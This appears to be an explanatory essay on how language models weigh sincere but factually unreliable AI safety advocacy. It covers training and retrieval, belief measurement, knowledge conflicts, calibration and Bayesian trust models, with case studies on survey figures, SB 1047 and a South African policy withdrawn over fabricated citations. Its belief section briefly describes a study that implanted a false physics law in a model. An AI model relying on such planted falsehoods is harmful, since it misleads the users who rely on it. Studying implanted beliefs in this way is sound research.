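# How language models should weigh sincere but factually unreliable AI safety advocacy

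## What the question is and how a language model takes in text

AI safety advocacy is writing meant to win support for measures against the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes open letters, campaign pages, position papers and draft bills. Its writers can be sincere and still give a wrong date, misdescribe a law or pass on a quotation that nobody can trace. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from this kind of text in training and read more of it when they search the web. People then ask these models what a law requires and whether a policy is wise. The question is how much weight the models should give such text. Part of this is the old question of when to trust testimony. The part about machines is new, and experiments can help answer it.

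An invented example puts the usual faults in one place. Suppose a campaign group publishes this paragraph:

> California's SB 53 became law in March 2025. It bars any company from releasing a new AI model until a state inspector has approved it, and Congress should go at least as far. As the head of safety at one leading laboratory told her staff, "We mark our own homework, and we always get an A." A company that earns money from releasing a model has a reason to interpret its own test results favorably, so outside reviewers who earn nothing from the release will catch some mistakes that the company's own staff would let pass.

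SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a real law, and anyone can check the first two sentences against the record. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the bill's entry on a legislation-tracking site, shows that the Senate held its final vote on 13 September 2025 and that the bill entered the statutes on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A careful writer might give any of these three dates, none of which is in March.

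The inspector is wrong too, because California's law doesn't require a company to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, certain developers of large models must publish how they manage risk, be more open about how they assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. In the text of the law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators say they intend "to create more transparency".

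The quotation has no name, date or document attached, so a reader can't find an original or prove that there isn't one. The last three sentences still make a decent argument, and it doesn't depend on any claim about California, including that SB 53 passed.

The question is what a model should take from the paragraph. Discarding all of it loses the paragraph's argument, while accepting all of it leads the model to tell users, wrongly, that a state inspector must approve new models. The author's politics don't help the model decide, because an opponent of regulation could make the same error by writing that SB 53 bars releases without an inspector's approval and will therefore drive start-ups out of California.

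### Two routes into a model

A language model takes in text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, or when a user asks a question, through a web search or an attached document. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate web crawlers for training and search. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User may open a page in response to a user's question. Anthropic divides the work in the same way between ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. If a site owner blocks the training crawler but allows the search crawler, a campaign page on that site could appear in a chatbot's answers without entering later training data. If the site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

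In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Training on the campaign paragraph makes the model slightly more likely to produce "March 2025" after words like "SB 53 became law in", but it doesn't store the paragraph in a file that the model can later open. A single update has little effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining data and tracked how probable the model found them. Knowledge built up through many tiny updates, and the effect of each faded unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that models learned some facts and forgot others throughout pretraining.

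Repetition therefore matters, and so does the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works behind them and some with fewer than fifty, and ran the roughly 8,900 resulting references through an automatic checker. Their formula for the quality of recall is

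quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the data. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, P and S alone explained 60 percent of the variation. The study concerns references and not statutes. If the pattern carries over, one wrong page about a famous law will sink among thousands of others, while a little-known state bill may have few pages about it apart from those its campaigners wrote.

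However, a model can give a wrong answer without having read it anywhere. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that models copy errors from their training data, but also prove that a model would make errors after pretraining on perfectly accurate text. These errors involve arbitrary facts that appear only once in the data. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. So if a chatbot wrongly dates SB 53 to March, that doesn't prove a campaigner made the mistake first.

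Text that arrives with a question sits in the model's context, the text it processes while it answers, and does not change the weights. It can be newer than anything in training, which is the main reason for letting models search. But a search can also return old text. Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* is dated 6 December 2026 on the website of the public radio station KUNM, but the page's metadata give 30 August 2024 as the last change. The story is about SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed a month after that change. A model that relied on the displayed date would conclude that California still has no such law. In fact, the state is already working out how to apply one, SB 53, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify*, and those choices will make some descriptions that are accurate today out of date.

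### When an answer counts as a belief

A chatbot that mentions the state inspector may only be repeating a page it has just read. As a working definition, a model believes that SB 53 requires approval if its answers fit that claim across different wordings and uses. For example, it says yes when asked directly, includes an approval step in a compliance checklist, and allows time for the inspector when asked how long a launch will take. This definition does not imply that the model has experiences or understanding.

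Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models are consistent enough for the word "belief" to be useful. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, and several of the decisions were the same choice worded differently. For example, they told the model to act if the probability was above 33 percent, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that won two points or lost one. A model that has one steady degree of belief and follows its instructions should make the same choice in all three versions.

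Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers on a case. For a yes-or-no decision j they assumed

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ above zero

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and αⱼ and βⱼ stay the same from case to case. If the answers to some questions fix z, and z then predicts the answers to the others, "belief" is a good description of what the model does. For the most capable models it was. The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and weaker models did much worse. In the best models a single request for a probability carried over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so simply asking is a fair way to measure. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that a model believes anything.

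Campaign text's effect on what a model believes is complicated to judge, because a model's beliefs can vary between conversations and between tasks. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case several times over and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in its replies came from the line of reasoning it had happened to follow. The same model may therefore believe in the inspector with the campaign page in its context but not without it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply models hold implanted claims, found variation between tasks in a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

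### Knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between two texts a model reads, or between a text and the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights alone. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), also counts contradictions within the stored knowledge.

Suppose the model has learned that SB 53 became law in September and then reads the campaign page. Xu and colleagues give two main causes for this kind of conflict: the model's stored knowledge is out of date, or the text is wrong. A model that always follows the text, or always follows its stored knowledge, will get one of these cases wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. A model that learned that Argentina are world champions should follow a text reporting that Spain beat them in the 2026 final, but it should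 not follow a planted falsehood.

How models respond to false text depends on details that should not matter. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models more often kept to the answer they had learned in training. Changing only the wording of the question shifted how often one model, Qwen3-14B, followed the text by 95 percentage points. When a fluent passage elaborating the false claim replaced the bare sentence, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 points. Campaign writing is usually fluent and elaborate too. These were small open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026, but they show why one question in one wording cannot establish what a model believes.

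A search can also return both the campaign page and the statute, so that the conflict is between two texts. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides such conflicts into six types, three of which matter most for policy. In a misinformation conflict, one text is false, as with the inspector. In a temporal conflict, each text was right when it was written, as with a 2024 news story and a 2025 law. In a conflict of perspective, the writers judge differently, for example on whether SB 53 goes far enough, and a model would be wrong to look for a false text. All seven models in the study fell short at resolving these conflicts. *MillStone* (2025) summarises an earlier and much larger test, with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which contradictions that seemed reasonable and were close to what the model already knew caused more confusion than blatant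 errors. The inspector claim is an error of this kind, because many laws do require approval before a product goes on sale.

Contradictions within the training data are the hardest to see. A model pretrained on text containing both dates may answer September to one phrasing of the question and March to another, and a user who sees only one answer has no sign of the conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such shifting answers mainly to conflicting information in the training data and identifies only two notable earlier studies of them.

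### Calibration

A model that has met conflicting texts can still serve its users well if it is honest about its doubt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain, it rains about nine times in ten, and the same match holds at every other level. Here are invented results for a model that answers 300 questions about AI laws:

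| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | overconfident by 20 points |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% | calibrated |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 70% | underconfident by 20 points |

The average confidence is 70 percent and 70 percent of the answers are right, so the two match on average. But a user learns nothing from whether the stated confidence in an answer is 50 percent or 90. The test therefore has to compare confidence with accuracy separately at each confidence level.

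Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But pretraining matches a model to its text, and text can be wrong. SB 53 passed in September, but if six in ten pages that date it give March, a model that faithfully reflects them will put about 60 percent on March. That would be a good prediction of what people write about the law, but not of when it passed.

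### Sincerity, accuracy and argument

The campaign paragraph raises three separate questions: whether the author sincerely believes what they wrote, whether the stated facts are right, and whether the premises support the conclusion. Answering one does not answer the others. The invented author is sincere and argues well, but gets two facts wrong and includes a quotation without a source. A cynical lobbyist might get every date right and still draw a conclusion that does not follow.

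A factual error directly undermines an argument only when the argument uses the mistaken fact as a premise. If the author had argued that a national rule would do no harm because California already requires an inspector's approval and no company has left the state, the error about SB 53 would have undermined that argument. The actual paragraph's reasoning about outside reviewers does not depend on the claim about SB 53. The error does suggest that the author was careless, so a reader should have less confidence in the author's other unchecked statements. How much less is a question of probability.

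In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) make a related distinction between the credibility of a source and the credibility of a message. To test how models react to sources, they make two competing claims equally plausible, so that only the named source can sway the answer. Sincerity bears on the credibility of the source, but it is a weak guide even to that, because people who believe what they write may never have looked it up.

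Propaganda, meaning text intended to deceive, needs separate treatment. Smolin and Wilder note that deception requires misleading someone knowingly. That knowledge changes what a reader can infer. A careless author makes mistakes both in statements a reader can check and in those a reader can't, so the checkable mistakes give a rough idea of the others. They may well favor the author's cause, but nobody placed them deliberately. A deceiver benefits from being accurate where readers are likely to check and putting falsehoods elsewhere, so a good record on checkable statements can be part of the deception. A sincere author also has more reason than a deceiver to correct a wrong date after learning the true one. Finally, ten pages from one propaganda office count as a single piece of evidence, whereas campaigners who each looked up SB 53 provide separate, if imperfect, evidence.

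A model usually cannot tell from a page whether a sincere campaigner or a propagandist wrote it. Sometimes both contributed, since a propagandist can invent a quotation and a campaigner can copy it in good faith. The campaigner's sincerity is then no evidence that anyone said the words.

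## Documented errors in advocacy and policy writing about AI

Real advocacy has the same faults as the invented campaign paragraph, though seldom all at once. The best documented example is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction.

### The survey of AI researchers

Two essays brought the claim to a large audience in the spring of 2023. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) told New York Times readers that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them saw at least a one-in-ten chance that future AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote in TIME magazine that "half of AI researchers"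 gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and later in the essay wrote "half of all AI researchers". Tegmark is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A version of his essay modified in August 2026 still has both sentences.

Both essays link to the same primary source, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 replies, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent. In one question, it asked people to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".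 The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent. Of the respondents, 48 percent gave it at least 10 percent, and another 25 percent gave it zero. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported these two groups together when the results first came out, but the New York Times essay omits the respondents who answered zero.

A later paper on the surveys, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows that 559 people answered this question. So the 48 percent comes to about 268 researchers, or 6 percent of those AI Impacts wrote to. That doesn't make 6 percent the true figure, because people who ignore a survey haven't disagreed with it. Let r be the share of the people contacted who answered, and s the share of the answers that were at 10 percent or more. The share p in the whole group then has to satisfy

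rs ≤ p ≤ rs + (1 − r)

With a response rate of 13 percent, and 48 percent of respondents answering 10 percent or more, the share of all surveyed researchers who would give that answer could be anywhere from 6 to 93 percent. The lower limit assumes that none of the researchers who didn't reply would have answered 10 percent or more, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. Neither limit is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about who replied, and the phrase "half of all AI researchers" leaves out this uncertainty.

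Tegmark also replaced "extremely bad" with extinction, which is more reasonable than it looks. To find out what respondents meant by the phrase, AI Impacts asked two random subsets about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 149 people asked about AI advances in general gave a median of 5 percent, while the 162 asked about humans failing to control AI gave a median of 10 percent. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the higher figure may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to a known tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) guessed from the two results that much of the "extremely bad" category did mean disasters on the scale of extinction.

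Harari and colleagues took their wording from these direct questions but their headcount from the whole survey. At least half the answers to the control question were 10 percent or higher, but 162 people answered it, not over 700. AI Impacts selected people because they had published at the conferences, not because they worked at leading companies.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 people took part. Grace and colleagues report these shares:

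| What the question asked about | Year | Answers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 48% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 41% |

The fall from 48 to 38 percent is too large to be sampling error, and the researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest. Anyone who still cites "half" based on the original question is therefore using an outdated figure. The paper also contains a small error. Its abstract gives these as the shares who said "at least" 10 percent, while its passage on the extinction questions has "greater than" 10 percent. "At least" must be correct, because the median answer to the control question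 was exactly 10 percent, and it would have been higher if 51 percent of people had answered more than 10.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports larger complaints about AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, says he read the questions and declined to answer. He objects that some require respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face notes that the survey did not recruit from the main AI ethics conferences, and suspects that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Others distrust the survey's funding, since AI Impacts has received money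 from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the threats to human survival.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has answered most of this. Its *FAQ* reports that the invitation didn't mention risk, that respondents were paid, and that 95 percent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page. Few people skipped the extinction questions. The answer counts look small because the software randomly gave each person one of several versions. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference to the answers, although they could compare only people who had replied. The most useful check concerns respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of advanced AI. Their median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent, the same as everyone's, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce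 that median. But the essays quoted the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more, and the median doesn't determine that share. Dietterich's objection also stands, because a high completion rate can't turn quick guesses into careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

A newer and larger survey asked about worry instead of probability. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation. A writer who reported that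 "only 3 percent of AI researchers believe in extinction risk" would misread the result, just as Tegmark misread the earlier one.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, and AI Impacts reports 4 percent. Both figures come from the same counts. Of the 99,516 people emailed, 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3 percent) were included in the analysis.

The original claim is too broad, because the survey doesn't show what half of all AI researchers think, and the question behind the 48 percent figure wasn't about extinction alone. The survey does show that a large minority of the published researchers who replied, and about half on one wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparable. That result held in a sample almost four times as large. Tegmark argued that people would act if this many astronomers feared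 an asteroid. His argument works about as well with 40 percent as with 50, but it is weaker if the people who replied were unusually worried.

Campaigners have since become more careful. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which supports a book warning of extinction, attributes the 48 percent to "respondents" and quotes the wording of the outcome. It still describes the 738 people as conference "attendees", although AI Impacts chose them because they had published papers there, and it doesn't mention that only 559 of them answered the question.

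### A government policy with invented references

South Africa's draft National AI Policy was a consultation document published by a government department, not campaign material. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, reports that Cabinet approved the draft for public comment and that it appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026. The public had until 10 June to respond.

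The news outlet News24 discovered that several of the academic journals in the reference list of South Africa's draft AI policy were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). At least six of the 67 citations, or 9 percent, were fabricated, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the finding and withdrew the draft. In his statement, reprinted in the law firm Fasken's bulletin *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he called unchecked AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation. His own summary of what went wrong is the headline of a later interview report, Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026). Lawyers have put citations invented by language models into court filings in the same way.

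The correction was thorough but slow. Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, and a gazette dated 12 June made it formal, so sources that date the withdrawal to April and those that date it to June can both be right. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi promised in September to produce a new draft by March. By the end of October, an official said the public would not see it before March 2027, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

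Official accounts of the affair contain errors too. In SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), a minister says the government published the draft for comment in March. Cabinet first approved the draft that month, but the gazette came out on 10 April. The agency's earlier story calls the draft a "bill", though it was a policy paper. A model that read only these two government pages could get the publication date wrong and wrongly conclude that the government had proposed a law.

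A model or training filter that preferred government documents to campaign pages simply because they were official would have accepted the fictitious references. The gazette is the best evidence of what the government published and when it withdrew it, because publication there makes those acts official, but a citation in a gazetted document doesn't establish that the cited journal exists. The fictitious references also don't discredit every idea in the draft. Fasken expects the policy's basic direction to survive because it rests on an August 2024 framework that remains in place.

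Besides the South African case, Tech Policy Press describes two official publications with faulty references, neither of them an AI policy. Outside researchers found errors in 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which later corrected some of the links. A White House report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and dozens of its footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in generated citations.

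### Both sides of SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Both supporters and opponents misdescribed the bill or its progress.

On 12 August 2024, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (Elmore and De Simone, 2024) asked supporters to call their representatives. It originally said the bill was stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee because of misinformation and lobbying by big technology companies. A reader on a forum that carried the appeal called this extremely misleading. Under the committee's rules, any bill costing the state more than $150,000 goes on a holding list called the suspense file until the budget is ready. SB 1047 was on that list with many other bills because of this rule, not because of lobbying.

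The appeal's defenders called the complaint a quibble, since companies really were lobbying against the bill and calls could help it pass. One of them added that the mistake had hurt the campaign, because the hearing was three days away and a supporter who believes a bill is stalled has less reason to call at once. A critic answered that the error still ran in a predictable direction, and that errors which regularly favour one side deserve the word "dishonest". Others preferred "misleading", because most people take "dishonest" to mean a deliberate lie. Both sides had a point about the direction of the error, since it made the opponents look more powerful than the record showed but also hid the most useful fact in the appeal, the date of the hearing.

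Elmore and De Simone corrected the text. The new version gives the hearing date, 15 August, and warns that the bill "risks getting watered down or failing to advance". That warning held up well, as the bill got through the committee with substantial amendments. One of them, requested by the AI company Anthropic, meant that the state could sue only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. But the old wording seems to have survived elsewhere. A podcast that turns forum posts into speech carries Elmore's *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (2024), and the text there turns to misinformation and lobbying without first mentioning the hearing. Correcting the original doesn't change such copies, so a model may read either version.

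The opponents' errors were about the bill itself. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, compares four of their claims with the bill's text.

The bill's critics often wrote that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The penalty was for perjury, which in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Other opponents portrayed the bill as a burden on start-ups and academics, but it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million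 to adapt. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to adapted models whatever their training cost, which Brookings attributes to a misreading of the word "developer". That claim needs checking against the draft current at the time, because the $10 million threshold was added only in the August amendments.

Brookings is less sure about the fourth claim. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, since developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. An amendment of 20 June had limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", a category that included unmodified copies. But the same draft also applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Li's reading was possible, and the legislators later added the missing words.

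Brookings supported its criticisms with quotations from the bill, which makes them easy to check, and it called one case ambiguous. It does not show that anyone lied, but it argues that the misdescriptions had consequences and that the false claim about certainty probably helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard from the bill. That lends some weight to the supporters' complaint about misinformation, even though misinformation had not put the bill in the suspense file. The tally of one corrected error against four claims does not show that the opponents were less reliable, because Brookings set out to examine opponents' claims and nobody examined the supporters' claims in the same way.

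### Miscounts and quotations

News organisations also make mistakes when they report on advocacy. In 2023 an open letter urged AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. TIME reported in an interview that the letter had 3,000 signatories and called for a pause on all AI development. It later corrected both points, since more than 30,000 people had signed and the proposed pause would not have covered most AI development. The errors made the letter look less popular and more extreme than it was. Readers could have caught the second error by reading the letter. The number of signatories is harder to check, and even a correct total doesn't establish that a particular well-known person signed.

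In 2025, headlines citing an MIT report announced that 95 percent of companies' AI projects fail, a statistic that appealed to people who doubt that AI is useful. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that gives much of its attention to AI risk, went back to the report's data. About 80 percent of the companies had never tested a custom AI tool, and 5 percent had put one into regular use, so about one in four of those that ran a test succeeded. The report's text misdescribed its graph in the same way, so someone who checked the headlines against the text would have found that they matched, and would have had to look at the data to see the mistake.

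Quotations about AI risk can be hard to trace even when the speaker is famous. Tegmark's essay quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton telling CBS that general-purpose AI may be 20 years away or less, but the link on the words "told CBS" goes to Tegmark's Twitter profile instead of the interview. The quotation may well be exact, and because the essay names the broadcaster, readers have somewhere to look, unlike readers of the invented campaign paragraph.

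The personal estimates that now dominate the extinction debate need the same care. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from 2026, reports odds from named people and does not mention the survey. It gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him in 2024 putting the risk above 50 percent. Both reports may be accurate, because people revise such numbers and answer differently worded questions. A model that repeats either figure should include the date and the original words.

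### How to check each kind of error

These cases prove that such errors occur on several sides and in official documents, but they cannot show how common the errors are. Each error came to light because someone had a reason to look, and people rarely write about documents that turn out to be accurate. The closest figures to error rates here are 6 bad references out of 67 and 26 bad footnotes out of 492, and both come from documents that drew attention because of their errors. Estimating the rate for advocacy in general would require checking every factual statement in a random sample of documents.

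| Kind of error | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents presented as a whole profession | "Half of all AI researchers" | Find how many people the survey contacted and how many answered that question |
| One question's answers reported under another's wording | "Extremely bad" becomes extinction | Read the question as respondents saw it |
| Percentage of the wrong group | 95 percent of AI projects fail | Recalculate from the data, as the report's own text may be wrong |
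| Misdescribed law | Jail for failing to foresee misuse | Read the bill as it stood on the day of the claim |
| Wrong cause for a real event | Lobbying stalled SB 1047 | Look up the committee's rules and see whether other bills met the same fate |
| Fictitious reference | South Africa's draft policy | Search for the journal first, then for the article in it |
| Quotation with no usable source | The invented head of safety | Look for a recording, transcript or document, and treat the words as unverified if there is none |
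| Misreported letter or petition | 3,000 signatories and a pause on everything | Open the letter, and for a famous name look for that person's own confirmation |
| Outdated statement | The 2022 survey share, or an old date for the EU's AI Act | Look for a later survey, amendment or official notice |

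## How far a sincere but careless source should move a belief

A model can check the campaign paragraph's claim about the state inspector against the text of SB 53, but for most statements in advocacy it has no such record to consult, and nobody has time to check every page. The model then needs a rule for how far someone's word should move a belief. Philosophers and psychologists have derived such rules from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

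### The updating formula

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer one of the simplest rules. They had laboratory instruments in mind, but their model fits a campaign group equally well. In its basic form it needs three numbers:

- h is the probability that the claim is true, as the reader sees it before hearing from the source.
- r is the probability that the source is reliable, which here means that it asserts the claim if the claim is true and never if it is false.
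- a is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim. It is the same whether the claim is true or false, because an unreliable source in this model takes no account of the truth.

If the claim is true, a reliable source is certain to assert it and an unreliable one does so with probability a, so the reader will hear it with probability r + a(1 − r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, and the probability is a(1 − r). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio L, which is how much more probable the assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false:

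L = [r + a(1 − r)] / [a(1 − r)]

The reader multiplies the odds on the claim by L. Suppose r is 0.6 and a is 0.5, so that an unreliable source is no more informative than a coin toss. The numerator is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and L is 4. A reader who starts at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A reader who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, or 31 percent, so the same source can rightly convince the first reader and leave the second doubtful.

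The value of a depends on what the source wants people to believe. Suppose an unreliable campaigner would assert nine in ten of the claims that help the cause and one in ten of those that hurt it. With r still at 0.6, L is about 2.7 for a claim that helps the cause, which raises a belief from 50 to 73 percent, and 16 for a claim that hurts it, which raises a belief from 50 to 94 percent. So if a group admits that a law it supports has a loophole, the admission deserves more weight than the group's praise for the law.

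An assertion is also evidence about its source. It changes the probability that the source is reliable from r to rh / [rh + a(1 − r)], which is higher than r if h is greater than a, and lower if h is less than a. If the coin-tossing source asserts something the reader thought 10 percent likely, the reader's trust in it should fall from 60 to 23 percent. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that, across their scenarios, people gave more weight to claims from reliable sources and trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim. In one scenario, a nurse or a drug addict recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough.

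### Learning from a track record

In Bovens and Hartmann's model a reliable source never errs, so one proven mistake shows that a source is unreliable. That sets r to zero and L to 1, and nothing else the source asserts should then move the reader. Few authors would meet that standard. Even the careful paper on the AI Impacts surveys has "greater than" in one place where it should have "at least".

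The philosopher Erik Olsson helped develop a model that allows for degrees of reliability. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, set out its two main equations. The reader doesn't know what share of the source's statements are true, and so spreads belief over all the possible shares. Call this spread τ and its average E[τ]. When the source asserts a claim,

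new belief = E[τ] h / (E[τ] h + (1 − E[τ])(1 − h))

so that L is E[τ] / (1 − E[τ]). An average of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4, the same as before. That is no accident, because a source that is perfect with probability 0.6 and tosses a coin otherwise is right 80 percent of the time.

For τ, von Sydow and colleagues use a Beta distribution, whose two parameters can be read as counts of true and false statements seen so far. Expected accuracy is the first count divided by the total. Suppose a reader starts with counts of 8 and 2, an expected accuracy of 0.8, then checks ten of the source's claims and finds four wrong. The counts become 14 and 6, and expected accuracy falls to 0.7. L falls from 4 to 2.3, so the next unchecked claim should move a belief from 50 percent to 70 percent instead of 80. The drop is modest because the starting counts weigh as much as the ten checks. A reader who was surer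 of the source at the start, with counts of 80 and 20, would end at 0.78.

The calculation assumes that the ten claims are a fair sample. If a critic picked them because they looked wrong, as critics usually do, the reader should lower trust by less. A bare count also leaves out how the errors came about. South Africa's draft AI policy had 67 references, six of them fictitious. If the other 61 are sound, the success rate is 91 percent, better than the 80 percent this reader expected. But an invented journal shows that somebody added references without opening them, which is a reason to doubt every reference that nobody has checked.

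What the reader checks the claims against also matters. Von Sydow and colleagues contrast comparing a source with outcomes, as when a birth shows whether a pregnancy test was right, with judging it by how well it agrees with what the reader already believes. Olsson's second equation uses agreement with existing beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues summarise earlier simulations in which isolated agents who revised their trust this way did no better than agents who never revised it, and often did worse, though some prior knowledge helped somewhat. In their own simulations, with networks of 50 agents who talked to each other, agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but some networks split into lasting opposed camps.

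A language model that judges pages by its stored knowledge may also mark down an accurate source. If its training data end in mid-2025, a page stating that SB 53 is law will look like an error. The model can avoid this mistake by checking the legislature's own record.

### Trust before any check

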